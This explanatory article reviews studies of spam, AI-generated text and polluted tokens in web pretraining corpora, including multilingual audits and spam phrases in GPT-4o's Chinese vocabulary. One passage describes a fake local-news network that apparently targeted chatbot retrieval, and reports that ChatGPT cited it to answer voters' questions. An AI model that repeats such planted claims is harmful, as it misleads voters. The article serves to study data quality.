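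The study's main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, caught 72% of fully AI-written English text on a standard test but only 36% of AI text in other languages. To measure false positives, the researchers ran it on crawls from before 2022, when there was very little AI text. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. If it caught 72% of the AI text in a set of mixed-language pages and wrongly flagged 28.5% of the other pages, a flagged share of 35% would mean a true share of only about 15%.

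Visokay and colleagues confirmed that these flags were mistakes by running Pangram's stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, of which it flagged two. They also scored the English and mixed-language pages with Binoculars, a different kind of detector that measures how predictable the text is to a language model. Binoculars detected 73% of the AI-written text on the same English test.

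The results vary a good deal by type of page:

| Type of page, August 2026 | Estimated share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most linked-to sites (top 0.001%) | 11.6% |
| Least linked-to sites (bottom 90%) | 27.5% |

The figure for pages without English is the least reliable. More than half of those pages were in languages that none of the test sets covered, and the test texts came from 2023 models. The true share is below 17% if the detector catches more AI text than the tests indicated, and above 17% if text from newer models is harder to detect.

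The 24% figure covers AI-written text, which only partly overlaps with spam. It includes the home page of a roofing company that used a chatbot to tidy up the text, and it would exclude a casino advert written by a person. AI text is also most common on sites that few others link to, whereas hackers look for sites with a good reputation to inject spam into. Mass-produced pages therefore add to the bulk of a corpus more than they contaminate its most trusted parts.

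Studies of new pages give higher figures. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-written text, cites 2025 research by the search marketing company Ahrefs that found AI content in 74% of 900,000 new pages. This can be consistent with a figure of 24% for all pages, because most pages in a crawl are not new.

The trends are harder to reconcile. Visokay and colleagues cite work by the marketing firm Graphite in which the AI share of new English articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. A level share would still raise the overall total, but it wouldn't by itself make the total rise faster. The difference may come from pages that aren't articles, or from owners using AI to revise existing pages.

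### The fake local news sites

The imitation local news sites that VisionHeight reported in October 2026 are mass-produced pages with a political purpose. VisionHeight first found 37 sites in six states, and later put the total at 460 pages, according to CyberScoop. Each state had five or six sites, which cited one another. Some posed as news outlets and others as opinion pages. The sites repeated the same statements about candidates hundreds of times, changing only the political issue.

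Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that ChatGPT was citing these websites, while Google's products did not promote them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of the total in NPR's test. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, it listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. NPR could not find out who ran the network.

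The pages were almost certainly aimed mainly at live retrieval. They answer questions a voter might ask a chatbot, and chatbots were citing them within weeks of the election on 3 November. A model pretrained on a crawl from October would normally come out too late to influence that vote. The sites let in AI companies' crawlers, which would serve either retrieval or pretraining.

The 460 pages would make up a tiny share of a later pretraining corpus. An average Common Crawl snapshot in Visokay and colleagues' study has 2.74 billion captures, so the pages would be about one in six million. Deduplication might reduce their number further, because pages that differ only in the name of an issue resemble the templated text that MinHash finds well. However, an assistant that searches the web needs to retrieve only one of these pages to repeat the page's claim.

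## What readers find in samples of multilingual corpora

Researchers can check a corpus by asking people who speak the language to read random documents from it. These readers can recognise keyword lists and bad translations that the filters missed, as well as kinds of spam that nobody thought to search for. But reading is slow, so the samples are small, and readers don't always agree on what counts as bad text.

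### The 2021 audit of 205 corpora

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, examined 205 corpora, each of which was one language's portion of one of five public datasets. They recruited 51 volunteers, who between them knew about 70 languages, to label up to 100 random lines from each corpus. In 87 of the corpora, fewer than half of the lines were usable, and 15 of those had no usable lines.

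Of the 87 corpora in which fewer than half the lines were usable, 67 came from the three datasets of translated sentence pairs, where a wrong translation also made a line unusable. The other two datasets, mC4 and an early version of OSCAR, contain ordinary text of the kind that developers use for pretraining. Of their 99 corpora, 20 had fewer than half their lines usable.

The average share of usable lines depends heavily on how languages are weighted. In mC4, it was 72% when every language counted equally and 93% when each counted in proportion to its size. More than 63% of mC4 sentences come from eight large European languages, all nearly perfect in the audit. A developer who checked a random sample of the whole dataset would therefore see few of the problems in smaller languages.

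The audit provides little evidence about spam. It had labels for text in the wrong language and text that was not language at all, but none for text in the right language that reads unnaturally. Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A grammatical casino advert would have counted as usable. The volunteers also read single lines, so they could not have noticed that gambling text surrounded a news article.

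### Unnatural text in HPLT v2

Later audits added the missing category. HPLT (High-Performance Language Technologies) is a European academic project that builds corpora from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, another nonprofit that saves web pages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of the project's dataset, which covers 193 languages. For 22 of these languages, native or fluent speakers read documents that had passed all the project's filters.

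For each language, readers examined 50 random documents from each of four groups: older crawls (2012–2014) and newer crawls (2017–2020) from each of the two archives. Russian had three readers and 600 documents. For each document, the readers judged whether most of it was in the right language, whether it looked pornographic, and whether most of it looked unnatural. Keyword lists for search engines counted as unnatural, and so did pages made up mostly of menus and other boilerplate.

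The share of unnatural documents averaged about 10% across the 22 languages. It was highest in Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, at 28%, followed by Chinese and Persian at 25% each. Pornography was rare, at 0–2% in most languages and 6% in Turkish.

These figures mostly describe pages that are bad throughout. If a document was longer than 1,000 characters, readers saw only the first 500 and another 500 from the middle. They would have missed spam at the end of a long article, and the spam they did see would not have made "most of the text" unnatural. The share of documents with some spam could therefore be higher than the share readers marked.

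### Harmonic centrality

Documents from the newer Common Crawl group were about half as likely to be unnatural as those from the other three groups. Burchell and colleagues think the cause is probably harmonic centrality, the link-based score that Common Crawl has used since 2017 to decide which domains to visit first. The score of a domain x is:

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

The sum runs over every other domain y, and d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. A domain that links directly to x adds 1, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no path to x adds nothing.

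Suppose 5,000 domains link directly to a newspaper and another 20,000 are two links away. The newspaper scores 5,000 + 20,000/2 = 15,000. If a spammer builds 200 junk sites that all link to one another, and no other sites link to them, each scores 199. Common Crawl will visit the newspaper first and may never get to the junk sites.

The Internet Archive's newer crawls were no cleaner than its older ones, so the web as a whole had probably not improved. But Common Crawl may have changed in other ways between the two periods, and nobody has tested the effect of the score separately. A hacked site also keeps its score, so the lower rate of unnatural text is not evidence of less injected spam.

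### HPLT 3.0 and the Czech annotators

Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, repeated the exercise on a larger corpus of about 30 trillion tokens. Speakers of 23 languages read between 50 and 1,000 documents each, with an average of 348 per language. They used four categories:

- Pornographic content.
- Artifacts, such as menu items, cut-off text, or headings run together with the text around them.
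- Unnatural text, such as keyword lists for search engines, large amounts of boilerplate, or very obvious machine translation.
- Text in the wrong language.

The results for unnatural text differ a great deal from those for the previous version:

| Language | HPLT v2: unnatural | HPLT 3.0: unnatural (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Asturian | 28% | 2–8% |
| Catalan | 14% | 0–1% |
| Chinese | 25% | 2–8% |
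| Czech | 9% | 24–30% |
| English | 13% | 0–5% |
| German | 2% | 5–13% |
| Persian | 25% | 8–15% |
| Russian | 18% | 2–5% |
| Slovak | 10% | 4–9% |

Some of the decreases may be real, because HPLT 3.0 contains far more recent Common Crawl data. Others may have occurred because readers could now put a page of menus in the new artifacts category. Neither explains why the Czech figure tripled.

One annotator marked 34% of Czech texts as unnatural, while another marked 1%. Oepen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to loose guidelines and the subjectivity of the category. For example, readers might disagree about whether a page of product descriptions with awkward grammar is spam or a normal web shop.

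The published interval for Czech, 24–30%, contains neither annotator's own rate. It accounts for sampling error but not for differences between annotators. If it comes from pooling the two annotators' labels, its midpoint of 27% implies that the stricter one labelled about four-fifths of the documents. An equal split would have given an estimate of 17.5%. Labelling more documents would narrow the interval but would not reduce the disagreement between the annotators.

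The same problem could affect any language in the table, and it would go unnoticed where only one person read the samples. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that Czech web text is worse than Russian. The comparison of old and new crawls in HPLT v2 is more reliable because the same people read all four groups without knowing where each text came from, so a strict reader would be strict about all of them.

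### What a sample of 50 can show

Suppose a reader finds two spam pages among 50 random documents. The observed share, p, is 4%. A standard way to calculate a 95% interval for the true share is Wilson's formula, where n is the sample size and z is 1.96:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.04 and n = 50, this gives (0.0784 ± 0.0665) / 1.0768, or 1.1% to 13.5%. The share of spam in the corpus could be more than three times the share in the sample, or about a quarter of it. The next table shows how the interval narrows for larger samples with the same 4% share. The last column gives the chance that a sample would contain no examples of a rarer type of spam found in 0.39% of documents.

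| Documents read | Spam pages found | 95% interval | Chance of missing spam with a 0.39% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1.1–13.5% | 82% |
| 348 | 14 | 2.4–6.6% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 3.0–5.4% | 2% |

The 0.39% figure comes from the Slovak part of FineWeb2. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) looked for a cheaper way to audit its 26.5 million documents. They gave a language model tools to search the corpus and read up to 300 documents, and asked it to write rules that pick out groups of bad pages. They could then count the matches across the whole corpus, while a native speaker read a random sample without knowing which rule had selected each page.

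The largest group was a machine-generated content farm spread over thousands of free web addresses. It made up 5.32% of all documents and 12.3% of all words. In one crawl from 2023, it accounted for 38.7% of the Slovak documents. The pages passed FineWeb2's filters because their Slovak was good enough for the language identifier and they were not near-copies of one another. The broadest rule for adult keyword spam matched 0.39% of documents, and the native speaker judged 84% of the sampled matches to be defective.

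An exact count of matches can still misestimate the amount of spam. The native speaker judged only 74% of the sampled content-farm pages to be defective, so the defective pages may be closer to 4% of the corpus than to 5.32%. The rules also miss any spam that they don't describe. In a random sample of 25 documents from the whole corpus, the native speaker found two defective, which gives an interval of 2% to 25% for the defective share.

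The Slovak study also found advertising text that was closer to injected spam. One rule matched an advertising widget that appeared on unrelated sites. A later run with a stronger model flagged 18,887 documents, or 0.07%, with advertising text inserted into articles, but no native speaker had checked them. Site owners often add advertising widgets themselves, so even a confirmed figure would include text that nobody had injected.

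### Why smaller languages are more exposed

Misidentified language is the best-documented problem in small corpora. Kreutzer and colleagues found that much of mC4's Shona text was really Kinyarwanda, and much of its Hawaiian was really Twi. An identifier that has no label for a language has to assign that language's pages to another one. HPLT 3.0's identifier had no label for Serbian in Latin script, and readers found that 66–75% of the corpus's "Bosnian" documents were in another language, mostly Serbian.

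Even an accurate language identifier can put many wrong-language pages in a small language's corpus, because large languages have so many more pages. HPLT v2 has about 503 million Spanish documents and 273,000 Asturian ones. Readers found that about 31% of the Asturian sample was in some other language, mainly Spanish. Mislabelling one Spanish page in 6,000 as Asturian would have been enough to produce the whole error.

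Most of these pages are not spam, but spam can enter a small corpus the same way. Keyword lists contain names, brands and sentence fragments, which give a language identifier little evidence. Some of the mislabelled Asturian documents were search-engine keyword lists made of song titles.

A small language also has fewer genuine pages to dilute the spam. If spammers added 50,000 gambling pages to HPLT v2's Spanish documents, those pages would make up 0.01% of the total, compared with 6.7% if they were added to its 701,000 Khmer documents. Bulk machine translation lets a publisher produce pages in a small language almost as cheaply as in a large one.

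The third reason is that developers usually design filters for English first. To build the Thai corpus described in *Mangosteen*, Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) had to change several standard rules, partly because Thai does not put spaces between words or full stops after sentences. FineWeb2 has an extra filter for languages that its language identifier confuses with a close relative, but according to Šuppa and colleagues, the filter applies only where more than 10% of the text is affected. Slovak falls below that threshold, although some Czech pages get into the Slovak corpus.

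But the HPLT readers did not consistently find more unnatural text in smaller languages. In HPLT v2, Chinese and Persian had some of the highest shares of unnatural text, while Scottish Gaelic had 3% and Bengali had none in 200 documents. Spammers may ignore many small languages because they offer too few customers. In some African languages, nearly all of the text comes from religious websites, so the corpus is narrow but not spammy. The evidence that smaller languages have worse data is therefore strong for misidentified text but much weaker for spam.

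### Gambling and adult text by language

Neither HPLT inspection covered Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese, although gambling spam is a known problem in South-East Asia. There is other evidence that this spam reaches Indonesian and Thai training corpora.

*Just Dork and Crawl* (2025) found the word "slot" on 95.2% of the hacked Indonesian websites it examined and counted it 715 times on a single page of an academic site. The same vocabulary appears in corpora. *Sailor* (2024), a paper on a family of South-East Asian language models, gives examples of near-duplicate text from the Indonesian part of CC100, an older filtered corpus, including a pair of garbled lists of online gambling sites. Oepen and colleagues counted "slot online" 33 million times and "judi online" (online gambling) 24 million times in the Indonesian text of HPLT 3.0.

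Phrase counts are hard to convert into page counts. If each page repeated "slot online" 715 times, about 46,000 pages would produce all 33 million occurrences. The counts also don't separate hacked sites from gambling companies' own pages or news reports about gambling.

The same list shows 20 million occurrences of the betting brand "mostbet" in Azerbaijani. In HPLT v2, the Azerbaijani corpus had only about a twentieth as many words as the Indonesian one. If the proportions are similar in HPLT 3.0, then relative to corpus size, "mostbet" is more than ten times as common in Azerbaijani as "slot online" is in Indonesian.

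Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues report that the Thai part of FineWeb2 contains text from gambling websites, which are illegal in Thailand. They ran the Thai documents through their own series of filters. The last filter, which targets adult content, gambling and personal information, removed about 4.5% of the documents it received, reducing them from 17.9 million to 17.1 million. Only some of these were gambling pages, but an earlier filter had probably removed many more by dropping texts of under 200 words. In the team's sample, such short texts were mostly low-quality or came from pornographic and gambling sites.

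Frequent adult phrases in HPLT 3.0 come mostly from Nordic and Romance languages. The Spanish word for prostitutes appears 549 million times in 725 million documents, yet readers marked only 0–1% of Spanish documents as pornographic. Both figures can be right, because 1% of the documents could contain every mention if each used the word about 76 times on average, which is plausible for keyword spam. Readers may also have marked some of those pages as unnatural instead of pornographic.

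Japanese had one of the higher rates of unnatural text in HPLT 3.0, at 13–23%. Some of it may be Japanese keyword spam from hacked sites outside Japan, because pipelines sort pages by language, not country, but no audit has determined how much. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that irrelevant content remained after quality filtering, so the corpus's developers blocked whole hosts if more than a very small share of their pages named a dating site or used a banned expression. They accepted that this would also block many harmless sites, which could easily include respectable sites with a few hacked pages.

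## Counting spam phrases in Chinese corpora and model vocabularies

A computer can search far more text than people can read, but someone must first choose the phrases to search for. Researchers who study Chinese corpora have avoided this step by looking for spam in the vocabulary of a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers build this vocabulary, a fixed list of tokens, from the character sequences that recur most in a sample of text. A spam phrase that is common enough in the sample gets its own entry. OpenAI publishes its vocabularies but not its training data, so these entries are one of the few clues to what the data contained.

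### How a phrase becomes a token

Most large language models use a method called byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a way to compress files. It works as follows:

1. Split the sample at spaces, so that a token can't run from one word into the next.
2. Break the text into bytes, the basic units of computer storage. A Chinese character takes up three.
3. Count every pair of neighbouring units, join the most frequent pair into a new token, and add it to the vocabulary.
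4. Repeat step 3, with each new token now counting as a unit, until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

Suppose a sample has 41 Chinese pages. One contains the lottery phrase 大发快三 67 times, like the news page in mC4, with a space after each repeat. The other 40 pages each contain the everyday word 大家 ("everyone") once, and no other pair of characters occurs more than 39 times. Starting from whole characters to keep the example short, and taking the leftmost pair when there is a tie, the first four merges are:

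| Merge | New token | Times the pair occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 大发 | 67 |
| 2 | 大发快 | 67 |
| 3 | 大发快三 | 67 |
| 4 | 大家 | 40 |

The lottery phrase becomes a token before "everyone" does, although it appears on only one page. BPE counts occurrences, so one very repetitive page can outweigh 40 ordinary ones.

The fragments 大发 and 大发快 also stay in the vocabulary, so one spam phrase can account for several entries. Tokens are numbered roughly in the order they were merged, so a low number indicates a sequence that was common in the sample.

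Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole advertising phrase can merge into one token. In English, "online casino" would remain two tokens, each of which could have come from an ordinary page.

### The GPT-4o vocabulary

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new vocabulary that covered languages other than English much better than the previous one. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 729*, Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, discovered the spam the next day by looking at the vocabulary's longest Chinese tokens.

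Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) quotes MIT Technology Review's count that more than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites. The spam tokens included "Beijing race car betting" and "China welfare lottery every day". The few exceptions included "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China". The magazine's first article on the subject, Zeyi Yang's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites*, gives the longest token's length as 10.5 characters. The token means "free Japanese porn video to watch", and the half character is probably a leading space.

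The 100 longest tokens do not support the claim in Language Log's post that such phrases account for 90% of the language used to train the model. These tokens are a tiny part of the vocabulary, and the part where spam is most likely to show up, because most ordinary Chinese words have one or two characters. A reader commented under the post that spammers "simply repeat themselves a lot, and in longer phrases".

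Another reader raised the more basic objection that the text used to build a vocabulary need not be the text used to train the model. OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from an uncleaned sample, then removed much of the spam before training. In that case, the vocabulary would reflect what OpenAI's crawlers or suppliers collected, but overstate how much spam GPT-4o was trained on.

Cai thought the problem was poor cleaning of the Chinese text, since the English tokens seemed fine. The article that Fanatical Futurist (2024) reposted suggests that the phrases came from websites that hijack unrelated content to spread spam. That would include injected spam, but a model's vocabulary does not show which pages a phrase came from.

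### Labelling the polluted tokens

Zhang and colleagues turned these observations into a systematic study in 2025. They define a polluted Chinese token as one that stands for undesirable, uncommon or useless content by the standards of mainstream Chinese, and they sort such tokens into five categories:

- Adult content, including innocent-looking phrases such as 青青草 ("green grass"), which refers to pornographic software.
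- Online gambling, such as 天天中彩票 ("everyday lottery").
- Online games, meaning mainly unofficial services such as pirate servers for the game Legend.
- Online video, such as 在线观看 ("watch online").
- Anomalous phrases, which are rare or out of place, such as "leave something for the master".

Twelve native speakers labelled GPT-4o's Chinese tokens. Six had doctorates in fields such as Chinese linguistics, sociology and computer science, and six were undergraduates. If they were unsure of a phrase, they searched Google for it in quotation marks and counted it as adult or gambling content if at least three of the top five results were. They were told not to agonise, because there was no absolutely correct label. The instructions suggested that "online big banana" was adult content but that "big banana" alone apparently was not.

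The team then fine-tuned a Chinese language model, GLM-4-32B, on the labels. This detector reads a token together with its top ten Google results and picks a category. The team ran it on the vocabularies of other models, with the following results for long tokens, meaning those with at least three Chinese characters:

| Vocabulary | Polluted long tokens | Share of long tokens | Adult or gambling only |
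|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 | 773 | 46.6% | 678 |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% | 8 |
| Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3 | 48 | 1.00% | 14 |
| GLM4 | 19 | 0.25% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% | 6 |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77% | 2 |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% | 0 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The gap between GPT-4o and the rest is much too large to be a labelling error. The smaller counts are less reliable. Qwen's 48 tokens include the names of Honor of Kings, a popular mobile game, and iQiyi, a mainstream video service. GLM4's include a recipe instruction to heat vegetable oil in a pan, and DeepSeek's include "sex life" and "sexual disease". A developer would have no reason to filter out most of these.

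The table also can't be used to rank the developers' training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's zero may indicate a clean corpus, but its vocabulary contains very few Chinese phrases of any kind. Of about 100,000 entries, fewer than 900 contain Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and nearly all of those are one or two characters long. Qwen's developers started from the same vocabulary and added common Chinese characters and words, so Qwen's low share may reflect how they chose the additions. Llama 3's 5.77% is based on only 104 tokens, six of which were counted as spam.

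### The 23% figure in the abstract

Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that "more than 23%" of GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens are pornographic or about gambling. But their own counts, 219 adult tokens and 459 gambling tokens, add up to 40.9% of the long tokens.

The 23% in the abstract matches the share of polluted tokens in the detector's training data, where 912 of 3,920 labelled tokens (23.3%) belonged to one of the five polluted categories. Those labelled tokens had two or more characters, so the abstract's figure seems to include two-character tokens, which are mostly harmless, and to count games, video and anomalous phrases as polluted. The paper also reports more than 3,500 long tokens, which fits only if two-character tokens count as long.

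The percentages imply about 1,660 long tokens in total, but a screenshot of the team's labelling tool shows 923. If 923 were the full total, the polluted share would be 84% instead of 46.6%.

### Estimating frequency from a token's number

Zhang and colleagues also tried to work out how often a phrase had appeared in OpenAI's data. They relied on Zipf's law, an observation about natural language that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If "the" is the most common word in a text, the tenth most common word should occur about a tenth as often. Since a token's number is close to a rank, the frequency F of token number i should be roughly:

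F(i) = e^a × i^b

Here a and b are constants. If Zipf's law held exactly, b would be −1 and token 100,000 would occur twice as often as token 200,000. The team trained tokenizers on open corpora, counted how often each token occurred, and fitted three such curves: a median, an upper bound and a lower bound.

They tested the bounds by fitting them on one corpus and applying them to another. In most pairings, at least 96% of the tested tokens fell within the bounds. For Dolma, an open English corpus, only 60–69% did when the bounds were fitted on other corpora. They also set the bounds wide enough to contain about 99% of tokens, so a high score on this test does not mean that the estimate for any one token is precise.

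The best-known estimate concerns token 185,946, the Chinese form of a Japanese adult film actress's name. It has three steps:

1. The median curve puts the name at 0.000085% of the Chinese text.
2. The name is only a small part of the text on the pages that mention it. The published numbers imply a share of about 0.017%, which the team measured in Common Crawl.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.5%, the estimated share of GPT-4o's Chinese training text that comes from pages with the name on them.

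Zhang and colleagues checked this by adding such pages to the Pile until the pages made up 0.5% of the text, then training a new tokenizer. The name became token 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Higher and lower shares gave clearly different token numbers.

In this check, the pages made up 0.5% of a whole corpus, mostly English text from the Pile, whereas the original estimate was for Chinese text alone. If Chinese was, say, 5% of OpenAI's sample, then 0.5% of the Chinese text would be only 0.025% of the whole. The reproduced token number therefore can't confirm both a 0.5% share of the whole corpus and a 0.5% share of its Chinese text.

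A 0.017% share also means that the five-character name appears about once in every 29,000 characters. The 0.5% therefore includes all the text on pages that may mention the actress only once or twice, and some of them could be ordinary pages with a little spam.

Zhang and colleagues further estimate that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello", but the two probably occur about equally often. 您好 is token 188,633, only 1.4% further down the list than the name, so the curve should give them almost the same frequency. The likely explanation is that their formula multiplies each token's frequency by its length. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, which accounts for a ratio of 2.5. The estimate therefore seems to compare how much text each phrase takes up.

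The method did better on a corpus that the team could inspect. It estimated that polluted content made up 3.13% of mC4's Chinese text. The team's own count, with each token checked by hand, was 2.14%, so the estimate was nearly half too high but of the right order of magnitude.

### The 2026 audit

Nobody has to guess frequencies from token numbers if the corpus itself is public. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, trained new tokenizers on 11 open Chinese corpora and on six years of Common Crawl. Several of the researchers had worked on the 2025 study. Their audit has four steps:

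1. Sample. They read documents from the start of the corpus until they have enough. For most corpora this was between 0.19% and about 2% of the text.
2. Train a tokenizer. They run BPE on the sample and count how often each resulting token occurs, so frequent spam phrases emerge without anyone having listed them.
3. Label the tokens. A fine-tuned GLM-4-32B reads each token with its search results and assigns it to one of the five polluted categories or to normal content. It agreed with the experts on 97.32% of test tokens.
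4. Aggregate. They add up the occurrences of the polluted tokens and divide by the occurrences of all long tokens.

To test the sampling, the team compared a 0.25% sample with the full text. The sample recovered only 77% of the tokens, but the ones it missed were mostly rare, and the category shares had a relative error of 4.25%. Processing the sample was 148 times as fast as processing the full text. This test measures only sampling error, so it can't detect mistakes that the labelling model would make on both the sample and the full text.

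The results, as percentages of long tokens, were:

| Corpus (Chinese part) | All polluted | Adult | Gambling | Video and games | Anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 83.38 | 76.10 | 0.56 | 5.18 | 1.53 |
| mC4 | 25.41 | 0.31 | 23.17 | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| HPLT 3.0 | 4.95 | 1.95 | 1.61 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| CulturaX | 3.36 | 0.15 | 2.45 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| ChineseWebText | 2.35 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 1.73 |
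| ROOTS | 2.02 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.79 |
| WanJuan | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| MAP-CC | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| SkyPile | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| CCI3 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| WuDao | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

The most polluted corpora are multilingual collections, whose developers applied much the same filtering rules to dozens of languages. The five cleanest come from Chinese institutions that used filters designed for Chinese text or drew on trusted sources.

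The contrast between OSCAR and mC4 fits their developers' approaches to filtering. mC4's list of bad words would have removed many adult pages, though it missed the lottery phrase on the news page. OSCAR's developers meant it as raw material for others to clean. Even so, OSCAR's 83.38% is higher than the figure for any of the six unfiltered Common Crawl snapshots in the same audit, possibly because of the sampling. The team read the first 1.53% of OSCAR, which could be unusual if the files are ordered. The team found little difference between reading from the start and sampling at random, but compared the two only on Common Crawl.

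CulturaX best indicates what cleaning can achieve. Its developers combined releases of mC4 and OSCAR, then blocked bad addresses, filtered documents on various measures and removed near-duplicates. Polluted tokens make up 3.36% of its long tokens, far below either source. In a cleaner edition of ChineseWebText, limited to pages with a high quality score, the share falls from 2.35% to 0.50%. Gambling drops from 0.22% to 0.02%, but adult content stays at 0.05%.

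Differences among the five cleanest corpora mean very little, because the labelling model's error rate of 2.68% is several times the total pollution in any of them. In principle, everything it flagged there could be a mistake, and some of it clearly is. One of the "adult" tokens from ROOTS is 性和透明度, which the paper translates as "sex and transparency". The character 性 can mean sex, but it is also a suffix like "-ity", so the token is almost certainly a fragment of a phrase such as "objectivity and transparency". SkyPile has a similar token, translated as "sex and accuracy".

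### Common Crawl from 2021 to 2026

The team took 1% of the Chinese text, or about 10 gigabytes, from the February crawl of each year. These are again percentages of long tokens:

| February crawl | All polluted | Adult | Gambling | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35.35 | 24.73 | 5.31 | 3.93 |
| 2022 | 61.87 | 54.53 | 1.05 | 4.75 |
| 2023 | 62.90 | 55.86 | 0.54 | 4.89 |
| 2024 | 34.83 | 28.01 | 1.48 | 3.86 |
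| 2025 | 38.01 | 30.53 | 0.74 | 5.05 |
| 2026 | 79.52 | 68.72 | 0.21 | 8.39 |

The share rose from 35.35% to 79.52% overall, but it nearly halved between 2023 and 2024 and then more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. One crawl per year is too few to tell whether the web changed that much or Common Crawl happened to fetch some very large adult sites in certain months. Labelling errors are a smaller concern, because when the team changed 2.68% of the labels at random, no year's total moved by more than 1.55 percentage points.

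Gambling's share fell almost every year. Growth in adult content could explain part of the fall, since the shares must add up to 100%. But gambling also fell from about 7% to 0.7% of the long tokens that were not adult content, so most of the decline must have another cause. Zhang and colleagues note that the decline coincides with stricter enforcement against cross-border gambling aimed at Chinese users. It doesn't conflict with Sucuri's finding of more gambling spam on hacked sites in 2024, because Sucuri covered sites in all languages.

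### What the percentages measure

Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that 68.72% of the 2026 snapshot is adult content. That figure is a percentage of the tokens that contain at least three Chinese characters, and the percentage of pages could be far lower.

Suppose a crawl has 95 ordinary pages and five spam pages. Most words on an ordinary page are one or two characters long, so the page might contain only 30 long tokens. A spam page that repeats its advertising phrases might contain 1,000. The spam pages would then supply 5,000 of the 7,850 long tokens, or 64%, while making up 5% of the pages.

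BPE exaggerates this difference because the calculation counts only long tokens. Spam phrases repeat word for word, so BPE merges them into long tokens, while most ordinary sentences occur once and stay in short pieces. The team also trained a separate tokenizer for each corpus and each year, so the set of long tokens differs between rows of the tables.

The online video category raises a different problem, because "watch online" and "free video" are normal phrases on a legal streaming site. Leaving out video, games and anomalous phrases would make proportionally little difference where pollution is high. The 2026 Common Crawl figure would fall from 79.52% to 68.93%, and mC4's from 25.41% to 23.48%. But the figure for ROOTS would fall from 2.02% to 0.23%, and WuDao's from 0.50% to 0.11%.

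HPLT 3.0 is the only corpus in the table with human judgments for comparison. Readers marked 2–8% of its Chinese documents as unnatural, and the audit classified 4.95% of its long tokens as polluted. The similarity is reassuring but may be partly luck, since the first figure is a share of documents and the second a share of long tokens.

The method would not work for English, because English spam phrases contain spaces and BPE splits them into words such as "casino". An audit of English would have to count whole phrases instead. When the team trained vocabularies of 150,000 tokens on each language's part of Common Crawl, they identified 76,404 polluted tokens in Chinese and 413 in English, but they warn against reading this as evidence that English text is cleaner.

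### Why the two figures for mC4 differ

The 2025 study estimated that polluted content made up 2–3% of mC4's Chinese text, while the 2026 audit reported 25.41%. The figures most likely differ because they have different denominators. The 2025 formula divides by all Chinese tokens, weighted by length, whereas the audit divides by long tokens only. The two results would agree if long tokens made up about 8–12% of the Chinese text, which is plausible because most Chinese words are short.

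But the 2026 paper describes its use of long tokens as following the 2025 study. If the earlier mC4 estimate also left out short tokens, the gap must come from something other than the different totals, such as the samples. The audit used 14% of a 71-gigabyte portion of mC4, and the earlier study used a random subset of unstated size. Running both calculations on the same sample would settle the question, but neither paper reports doing this.

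The 2–3% figure is the better estimate of how much of mC4 is spam, because it is closer to a share of the text. The 25.41% figure is more useful for comparing mC4 with other corpora in the same audit.

### Spam sites and trusted pages

Neither study separates sites that exist to publish spam from trusted pages with injected spam. The name of a betting site counts the same on the site's own home page as at the bottom of a hacked news article. The 76.10% for adult content in OSCAR could come almost entirely from pornographic sites, which a URL blocklist can remove.

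In CulturaX, gambling phrases outnumber adult ones by about 16 to one even after cleaning. This is weak evidence that a larger share of the gambling text than of the adult text was injected into reputable pages, because blocklists work on sites with nothing but spam and tend to miss hacked ones. Liao and colleagues did find a gambling campaign on hundreds of Chinese government and university sites. But gambling businesses that move to new addresses after each ban would also escape a blocklist, and Zhang and colleagues think such sites keep reappearing.

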